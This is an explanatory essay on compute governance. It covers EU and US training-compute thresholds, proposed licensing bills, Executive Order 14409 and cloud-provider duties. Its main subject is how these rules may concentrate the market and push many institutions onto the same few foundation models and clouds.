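# Compute governance and the risk of foundation-model monoculture

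## Compute rules, foundation models and monoculture

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by controlling, monitoring or allocating the chips and data centres it needs. Governments do this when they restrict chip exports, require developers to report large training runs, or decide who gets time on public supercomputers. Critics object that such rules work best when few companies own the computing power and build the models, and that the rules may help keep the number of those companies small. Society would then rely on a few AI models running in a few companies' data centres, and one fault, outage or bias could affect much of society at once. This kind of reliance is called monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can kill a whole field of a single crop.

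Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patient records, a bank uses the same model to screen loan applications and a ministry uses it to sort benefit claims. All three buy it from one company, and it runs on one cloud. If the cloud loses power, all three lose the service at once. If the model tends to treat a person with a double surname as two people, the same person may have a muddled medical file, a refused loan and a late benefit payment. This can happen even if each institution chose the best model on the market.

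If three institutions each used an unrelated system that failed on one day in a hundred, all three would fail together on about one day in a million. If they shared one system that failed just as often, they would fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures across the three institutions is the same in both cases, at three per hundred days, but with a shared system they happen at the same time. This does extra harm mainly where institutions act as each other's fallback or where one person needs several of them at once.

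Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, linked AI regulation to monoculture early, in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that proposals to let only licensed companies build the most capable models would leave a handful of companies able to do so. Thousands of apps already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in it could exploit all of them. Similarly, a job applicant could be rejected by every employer because they all used the same screening tool. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, extended the argument to export controls and to bans on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

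### Foundation models and training compute

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many others then adapt to their own uses. Chatbots and AI agents run on foundation models. During training, the computer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the prediction error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Law already uses this measure. The European Commission, for example, includes training compute above $10^{23}$ FLOP in its test for a general-purpose model.

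Outsiders can estimate the figure. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives the usual rule:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx c \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For training, $c$ is about 6, because the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. Answering a question takes only the two prediction operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the rule counts only the active parameters.

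The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives about $6 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \times 33 \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{25}$ FLOP for training. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about $2 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \times 1{,}000 \approx 10^{14}$ FLOP. Training the model therefore costs as much arithmetic as writing about a hundred billion such answers. (The estimate ignores later fine-tuning, failed experiments and the extra work of reading long documents, so it is good only to an order of magnitude.)

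Training a large model also takes much more hardware than running one. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days for the main training of a 688-billion-parameter Korean model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests in which a single server with four AMD accelerators ran DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and produced about 1,300 tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. These are different models, but the contrast holds generally, so a regulator has a fair chance of finding a large training run but almost no chance of finding every copy of a model in use.

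Serving a model to the public takes a lot of compute, because small uses add up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to answer its users, who number about a billion. A company that wants to sell a popular model therefore needs large data centres both to build it and to run it.

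### Why governments reach for chips

A government that wants to influence AI could target data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the most effective target. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, and bases its case on four properties of chips.

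- **Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, with power and cooling to match, which are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts. By November 2026 the largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million such chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A satellite image still cannot show which program is running inside, so the regulator needs the owner's help for that.
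- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off from it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Nobody can recall a published algorithm in this way. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.
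- **A concentrated supply chain.** In 2024 one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the renting of computing power outside China.

These properties help governments with visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to see who is developing what. A government might require cloud providers, which rent out computing, to identify their customers and report very large jobs. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for instance by paying for university researchers' access. Enforcement means acting on violations, which a government can do by having a cloud provider shut off a developer that ignores safety law, or by building limits into the chips themselves.

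Concentration is therefore an advantage in this argument. Sastry and colleagues extend the point beyond chips, noting that only tens of organisations develop frontier AI and that this also makes the supply chain easier to govern. Three cloud companies are easier to supervise than three hundred, so a regulator has some reason to tolerate a concentrated market.

The same authors warn that centralising control over large stocks of compute carries serious risks, because economies and politics increasingly depend on it. On the technical side, an attacker could seize a remote off-switch, and a register of who computes what would attract thieves. Politically, companies may capture the regulator, and governments may use their power to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities. The authors add that public subsidies given as cloud credits can further strengthen the big cloud companies.

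Their main safeguard is to exempt small users. They calculate that renting enough compute for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have cost at least $100 million at the time, far more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford. This addresses the worry about burdening small users better than the worry about competition, because a company that hopes to challenge the leaders must eventually cross the threshold. The threshold is also fixed, while training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that pace, the largest run would exceed a limit set at ten times the current largest in about a year and a half.

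### Concentration is not the same as monoculture

Market concentration means that a few companies hold most of a market, whereas monoculture means that many users rely on the same model or on models and services that share components. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses the term narrowly, for cases where one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type. The opposite, polyculture, is the use of different algorithms for different decisions. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) also counts systems that are merely built alike, for example from the same training data. This wider sense suits foundation models better, since two customers seldom run identical software from end to end, even when they use the same model.

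The number of companies selling models does not determine how varied those models are. DeepSeek alone released two V4 models of different sizes, and a customer could use one to check the other, though models with a common design and similar training may well share weaknesses. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. If that pattern holds outside trading, breaking up the largest providers would do little to increase diversity.

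*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines "digital monoculture" as an industry in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar weaknesses. Such an industry is a real possibility. But the trading study gives reason to doubt that more competitors would eliminate the similarity, which is easy to assume when the definition combines having few developers with having similar products.

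### Model, provider and cloud

Users can share a dependency at three layers, and what goes wrong differs from one to the next.

Applications built on the same foundation model share its parameters, and therefore its errors, biases and vulnerabilities to attack. Applications built on different models can still depend on the same model provider, the company that develops the models and sells access to them. A faulty update, a change in terms of service, a bankruptcy or a government order can affect customers of all the provider's models at once, even if those models make quite different mistakes. Model providers can in turn depend on the same cloud, the layer of physical machines, where a power cut or a network fault can take several of them offline together.

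Reliance on a shared model does not always coincide with reliance on shared hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A bank that buys one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic may therefore still depend on a single data centre. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server shares the model's errors with thousands of other users, but keeps working when their cloud goes down.

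Customers often cannot tell how much they rely on the same suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), an analysis of British financial regulation, points out that the infrastructure beneath the models is more concentrated than the supply of models, and that no single firm can see how many others rely on the same supplier. A bank can ask its provider for a list of subcontractors, but it has no way to learn whether its competitors' lists look the same.

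### The chain from rule to harm

The case against compute rules depends on four claims: that a rule reduces the number of suppliers, that fewer suppliers mean more users depend on the same ones, that this shared dependence produces uniform decisions or correlated failures (failures that coincide more often than chance would produce), and that these do more harm than the easier oversight prevents. Each claim can be true, partly true or false independently of the others.

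Much of the doubt about the opening link concerns how concentrated the market would be without compute rules. Corrigan names four chokepoints through which large technology companies can hold back rivals: computing resources, data, access to models and the distribution of products. All four would exist without any compute rule, so a critic of such a rule has to show how much concentration it adds. Kapoor and Narayanan give another reason for doubt in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), observing that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. This is in tension with their own claim that restrictions concentrate the market, since a rule that cannot stop capable models from spreading might seem unable to make them scarce. Both claims can be true, however, because the rule affects some people more than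 others. A hospital or a bank buys only from suppliers that obey the law, so a licence requirement can narrow its choice while doing little to stop someone who ignores the law.

Having few suppliers leads to shared dependence partly because of simple arithmetic. If a hundred hospitals each choose one of three providers, at least thirty-four must choose the same one. But a hospital can reduce its dependence by keeping a second contract in reserve, and having many suppliers doesn't prevent shared dependence if every hospital chooses the same one.

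Bommasani and colleagues found mixed evidence that shared components make outcomes more alike. They compared how often the same people received a bad result from every system with the rate expected from the systems' separate failure rates, and called any excess outcome homogenization. Sharing training data reliably increased it across three datasets, but sharing a foundation model did not always do so. Training only a thin layer on top of an unchanged model gave more uniform results than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. The models they tested, CLIP and RoBERTa, are small and old by present standards. Many customers now adapt a model by writing instructions and leaving its parameters unchanged. This is closer to the method that produced more uniform results, but the resemblance is not enough to predict how current systems will behave.

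Even uniform decisions need not be harmful on balance. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether employers use one algorithm or many, because the second employer can still hire the first's runner-up. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the rankings. The argument about numbers depends on a job refused to one applicant going to another. It does not apply to an outage or a wrong medical summary, where nobody gains what the patient loses. A government has to weigh losses of that kind against the benefits of having few companies to inspect, including that one repair to a shared model reaches the hospital, the bank and the ministry together.

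## How thresholds and licences affect who can offer a model

Governments have two main ways to control who may offer a powerful model. They can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, or require developers to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model. The thresholds now in force in Europe and the United States require developers to test, document and report, but not to wait for permission. Licensing remained a proposal until 2026, when the US government began in practice to clear some of the most capable models before release.

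### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
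| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ operations | Report training plans, safety-test results and security measures to the government | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning that its failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may contest the classification. The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable. Developers below the threshold still owe technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Those who release a model under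 a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model is classified as a systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for companies with a turnover below €500 million the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

California's law has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a transparency report on release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. New York uses the same two tests. A federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, contains similar duties and adds a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*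 (2026). It would also exempt more small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws have no revenue test for their basic tier.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the $10^{26}$ threshold into American rules. The order applied it to models in general and set a much lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California and New York still use the $10^{26}$ threshold.

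DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. This estimate is too close to the European threshold to show which side the model falls on, but it is only a tenth of the American threshold. A hospital or a bank can therefore choose among capable models that fall below every American threshold. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that the state laws narrow the choice of ordinary customers today.

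The reason may weaken as training runs grow, because a fixed threshold written for the leading developers eventually applies to those behind them too. The European Commission can raise the European threshold without a new law, but only the legislature can change California's.

### Modifying another developer's model

Many companies that sell AI products adapt a model that someone else trained, so the number of sellers depends partly on how the law treats modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original used, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. If the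 original carries systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the heavier duties that apply to such models. Otherwise, it has to document only its modification.

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes V4-Pro on a billion tokens of its own records. By the usual rule this takes about

$$6 \times 49 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{9} \approx 3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

A third of the original's training compute is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times as much. The group would have to train the model on 11 trillion tokens to reach it. The rule gives hospitals, banks and most start-ups no reason to avoid modifying a model.

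It could discourage a company that wants to retrain an open-weight model heavily, for example to improve it in a language the original handles badly. At Sastry and colleagues' price of at least $100 million for $10^{26}$ FLOP, a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would cost about $3 million. Legal work costing $1 million would add a third to that. The company might stop just short of the threshold, or start from a smaller model, which would have a lower threshold.

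The rule also makes it much easier, legally, to lightly adapt a leading model than to train a rival. That keeps many sellers in the market, though their products share a base model. A customer who compares ten medical assistants may be comparing ten sets of instructions given to the same model. If lightly adapted models behave more alike, as Bommasani and colleagues found in older systems, the rule could encourage monoculture even as the number of companies grows.

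### Fixed costs and exemptions

Complying with a threshold costs about the same whatever a company's size. Lawyers have to read the same statute, and a team that tests for help with biological weapons needs the same specialists whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. As an illustration, suppose this costs $10 million a year. That is 20% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million, and 0.1% of the revenue of one that takes in $10 billion. (The $10 million is invented to show the arithmetic, and actual costs under these laws may be far lower or higher.)

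The comparison overstates the burden under the American laws, because California does not require a safety framework from a company with $50 million in revenue. That requirement begins at $500 million, where the same $10 million is 2% of revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure for a young AI company, which may spend a great deal before it sells anything. The hypothetical $10 million fixed cost is at most a tenth of the compute cost of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run. At the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a run costs about $10 million at the same rate, so the fixed cost would double the total. Including salaries, data and failed experiments makes the share smaller in both cases, but the tenfold difference remains. The objection that fixed costs keep out newcomers is therefore considerably stronger against the European threshold than against the American one.

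One of the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act, deals with this by counting spending as well as revenue. In its July 2026 version, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, there are three tiers:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It publishes transparency reports and reports critical safety incidents.
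- A *large* frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It also publishes a safety framework, registers with the government and pays for an independent audit each year.
- A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed body that continuously assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough.

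If each company paid $10 million a year, an invented figure, one at the bottom of the large tier would pay $30 million over three years, or 3% of its development spending. One at the bottom of the very large tier would pay 0.3%. The smaller company would still pay a larger share, but a cost of 3% is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. The bill would also let the regulator raise all the thresholds by rule, which would keep followers out of the tiers meant for leaders.

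The exemption below each threshold favours small developers, since the leaders bear costs that their smaller rivals avoid. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that smaller innovators could spend their time on technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". A company loses this benefit when it crosses the threshold, so a developer just below it has some reason to stay there. If several do, customers will have plenty of medium-sized models to choose from but few at the top. That would matter little to a bank that uses a model to sort its mail, but more to a software company that wants the best coding agent and has two or three to pick from.

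### The case for licences and against them

A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, whereas a reporting rule lets it release the model unless someone stops it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that governments should set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, a released model is hard to keep from misuse, and capabilities spread quickly. The strictest enforcement method they considered was requiring a licence to deploy a model, or even to train it. They acknowledged that companies might capture the regulator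 and that a badly designed regime could hold back innovation.

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the US Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which would have put the office in the Department of Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Licences could protect established companies from competition, as Kapoor and Narayanan feared. The head of a leading company was asking for them, which added to the concern. Waiting for approval probably costs an applicant more than the direct expenses of a licence. A new company with one model to sell might spend $20 million a month on staff and data centres. If approval takes six months, the company spends $120 million before its first sale, twelve times the illustrative cost of a year's compliance. An established company that waits equally long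 for its next model can keep selling the previous one.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the law would apply only to developers who can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so the cost of chips excludes nearly everyone before a licence does. This is true of the smallest companies. The argument is weaker for the fourth or fifth competitor, which can afford the chips but may not be able to raise money while its release date depends on an official's decision.

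They can also point out that licences restrain the leaders first, because the leaders build the most capable models. While a leader waits for approval, followers whose weaker models fall below the threshold can narrow the gap. Whether this helps competition depends on how the regulator treats the followers once they reach the threshold. They lose little if the regulator has learned to decide quickly by then, but they may lose a good deal if it still requires tests designed around the leaders' products.

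Having no licence is not neutral either, because the large companies then largely write their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups made this point in a letter to the Senate that September. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards with mandatory, independent audits, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. The signatories include Public Knowledge and Economic Security Project Action, which also campaign against monopolies. The letter does not discuss competition or how to keep binding standards from favouring the companies that can most easily meet them.

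### Executive Order 14409

The United States got something close to licensing in the summer of 2026 without a statute. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Under the order, the government measures a model's abilities against a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", its developer can join a voluntary framework. The framework provides for access to the model up to 30 days before release and lets a group of "trusted partners" use it before the public does. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

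On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The staged release had delayed general access by at least twelve days.

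The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licence, although none would alone. Under de facto licensing, developers wait for government approval before release even though no statute requires it. The critics' main evidence is the timing. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request to hold back its own. A company that has just seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse such a request.

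The Center is a think tank that opposes the administration on most matters, and its account shows that OpenAI agreed to a request. Outsiders cannot know what would have happened if the company had refused. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But a later article supports the description. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

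Secrecy makes the arrangement harder on newcomers. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. OpenAI could discuss its plans with officials directly. A company without that access has no public text explaining what its model must pass, how long the review takes or how to appeal. The Center for American Progress also worries that a president could play favourites by clearing one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or by giving a friendly organisation early access as a trusted partner. It does not report that either has happened.

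After the order, the White House reached an accord with frontier developers in September 2026. The SI Force, the White House body in charge, has since given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The cost of an audit is again largely fixed. Developers would also be looking for auditors at the same time, and auditors may well serve the largest customers first.

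The check that GPT-5.6 passed depends on measured capability rather than training compute, so it could cover a small, efficient model that does well enough on the benchmark and miss a huge but mediocre one. The order and its aftermath therefore provide limited evidence about licensing and none about whether compute thresholds shut developers out. They show little about how a small developer would fare under licensing, because the two companies held up that June were market leaders and OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks.

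### The bills of late 2026

Three bills before Congress would write government control over model releases into law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, provide for advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mostly in who tests the models and in what happens if the government does nothing.

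The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release from his office carried by Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. Developers would have to wait if the government were slow, so this bill exposes new companies most directly to the cost of delay.

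The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a floor that states can build on, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

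Testing by public officials could save small developers the cost of hiring specialists, depending on who pays for the testing. It also gives the regulator another reason to tolerate a concentrated market, since an agency short of experts would struggle to place evaluators in thirty companies.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to regulating compute directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. Computing power is one of the main inputs. The effect on competition would depend on how the center wrote the limit. A uniform cap on computing power would bind the largest developers first and give the others time to catch up, but a cap on how fast each company may grow could preserve the leaders' advantage.

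The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version lets a developer release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which roughly means a pressing danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order to stop lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. At a hearing the Secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a big stick attached. A newcomer would face far less uncertainty under these terms than under MONITOR, because silence from the government counts as permission. (The July version would also have barred states from adding their own rules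 on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The revised bill dropped this.)

Senate leaders have been negotiating another bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. It would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies that have them.

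None of these proposals is law, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it is not yet clear which committees will lead on AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

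The bills could encourage monoculture however many companies survive. If every model has to pass the same few tests, developers will train their models to pass them, and a weakness that the tests miss can reach the market in all the models at once. The July version of FRONTIER provides for annual reports to Congress on the market for verification organisations and on their independence from the AI industry. The reports could usefully also cover how much the organisations' methods differ.

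## How compute rules favour large cloud providers

Thresholds and licences bind the company that trains a model. Governments can also impose duties on the company that rents out the computers, much as they use banks to catch money laundering. Some of these duties cost a large cloud provider less than a small one, and American export rules have at times offered certain providers easier access to chips than they offered competitors.

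### Clouds as regulatory intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers to check on AI developers. Regulators otherwise depend largely on what developers report about themselves. One provider typically serves several developers, so a regulator can reach them all by supervising it. A provider can also stop renting chips to a customer at any time, whereas a government has little control over who uses a chip after it is exported. The proposal gives cloud providers four roles: securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing.

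As a securer, the provider guards its buildings and networks so that nobody can steal a model or shut it down. Size helps most in this role, because a team that watches for intruders costs about the same whether it protects a thousand chips or fifty thousand. Heim and colleagues note that developers who share a provider all benefit from its investment in security. Those developers are also all exposed if an attacker breaches the provider, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have breached compute providers before.

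Record-keeping adds little cost for cloud providers of any size, because they all already log who rented which machines and for how long in order to bill customers.

Verification means checking who the customer is, what kind of job it is running and how much computing the job has used. A provider can probably do all of this without reading the customer's code, because different jobs use chips differently. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load on a service that answers the public rises and falls with demand. The provider cannot tell from these patterns what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their data. A hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, can pay engineers to build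 these tools, while a small cloud company would probably have to buy them. But the small company may have only twenty customers and know them all, while the hyperscaler has to find the few that matter among an enormous number of accounts.

A cloud provider that enforces compute rules has to restrict a customer's computing or refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence. This is technically easy but can be ruinous for a small provider. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to its share prospectus, and a company that depends so heavily on one customer can hardly afford to cut it off. A hyperscaler could survive the loss, but it may own part of the developer it is supposed to police.

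Large technology companies also train models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use, since otherwise a developer could escape them by owning its data centres. Google's cloud business would then keep records on Google's own researchers, a weaker check than records kept by an outsider.

The paper predicts only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would cover only clouds able to host very large computing jobs and customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. Those limits should protect small web hosts, but they would do less for a specialist cloud trying to win those customers from Amazon or Microsoft. Such a company would struggle most with security.

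### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to identify their customers before renting them chips, much as banks must identify theirs before moving money for them. For example, if a foreign company wanted to use 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, an American cloud provider would first have to establish who the company was.

1. The provider collects the company's name, address and payment details, and traces its owners in case it is a front for someone else.
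2. It estimates how much computing the order allows. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A hundred days is $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, so the total is

$$30{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

3. Once the rental begins, the provider checks from its own measurements whether the job looks like training and how much computing it has really used.
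4. If the job is a training run above the legal threshold, the provider reports it to the government, and it keeps the records in case investigators later need to trace a harmful model to its maker.

The customer could try to avoid a report by renting 10,000 chips from each of three clouds, although large training runs work best with all the chips in one place. If the customer managed to split the job, the government would notice only if it added up the reports from all three clouds and each cloud had identified the same owner.

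President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for checks of this kind on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the general duty never took effect. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging Congress to require know-your-customer controls at cloud providers. That November, a new, narrower export rule required data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether companies in China and certain other countries own or control their customers.

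### Privileges for trusted clouds

In October 2024, the US Commerce Department extended its "validated end user" programme to data centres, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A data centre that passed one demanding review could then receive chips without a separate export licence for each shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It put the United States and 18 close allies in a top tier with few restrictions and barred China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries, Poland and Brazil among them, fell into a middle tier with limits on how many chips they could import. A company could escape the country limits by becoming a validated end user, in one of two ways. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, universal status was open only to companies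 based in the top tier. Companies from almost anywhere else could apply for national status. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

The table gives the limits for data centres in the middle tier, counted in H100 chips or their equivalent. The figures come from Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, and from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

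| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company placing a small order | 1,700 chips without a licence |
| All buyers without trusted status, together | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington |
| Company with national status | 320,000 chips |
| Company with universal status | Under 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier, and at most 25% in all of them |

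The percentages favoured size. A company with universal status and a million chips could put almost 70,000 in one middle-tier country, more than all the buyers without trusted status could normally import together. A company with 100,000 chips could put fewer than 7,000 there. (Universal users based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their chips at home, as an article on the legal site Mondaq explains.)

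A local cloud that outgrew the small-order limit could compete for a share of the country's 50,000 chips or apply for national status. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that it could also work with a company that held universal status. National status allowed a great many chips, but applicants had to meet FedRAMP High, a strict American government standard for cloud security, along with requirements on ownership, staff and supply chains. The largest American clouds already sold services that met the security standard, while a cloud in Warsaw or São Paulo would probably have had to build such services from scratch.

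Under the Bureau's rule, the owner of the chips applied, even if another company owned the building or provided its physical security, although the other company might have to give written assurances. Small cloud providers could therefore have rented space from an operator with good security. How many would have managed this is unknown, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

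### What replaced the Diffusion Rule

The rule remained formally in place until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it and dropped the worldwide limits. The new regulation still gives American cloud providers an advantage in five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States and the exporter files reports.

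A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre in Johor must wait for a licence, while Amazon can build there without one. This exemption depends on a company's nationality, not its size, so CoreWeave also qualifies. The licence requirement covers far fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule did. A Polish cloud provider, for example, no longer faces a national limit.
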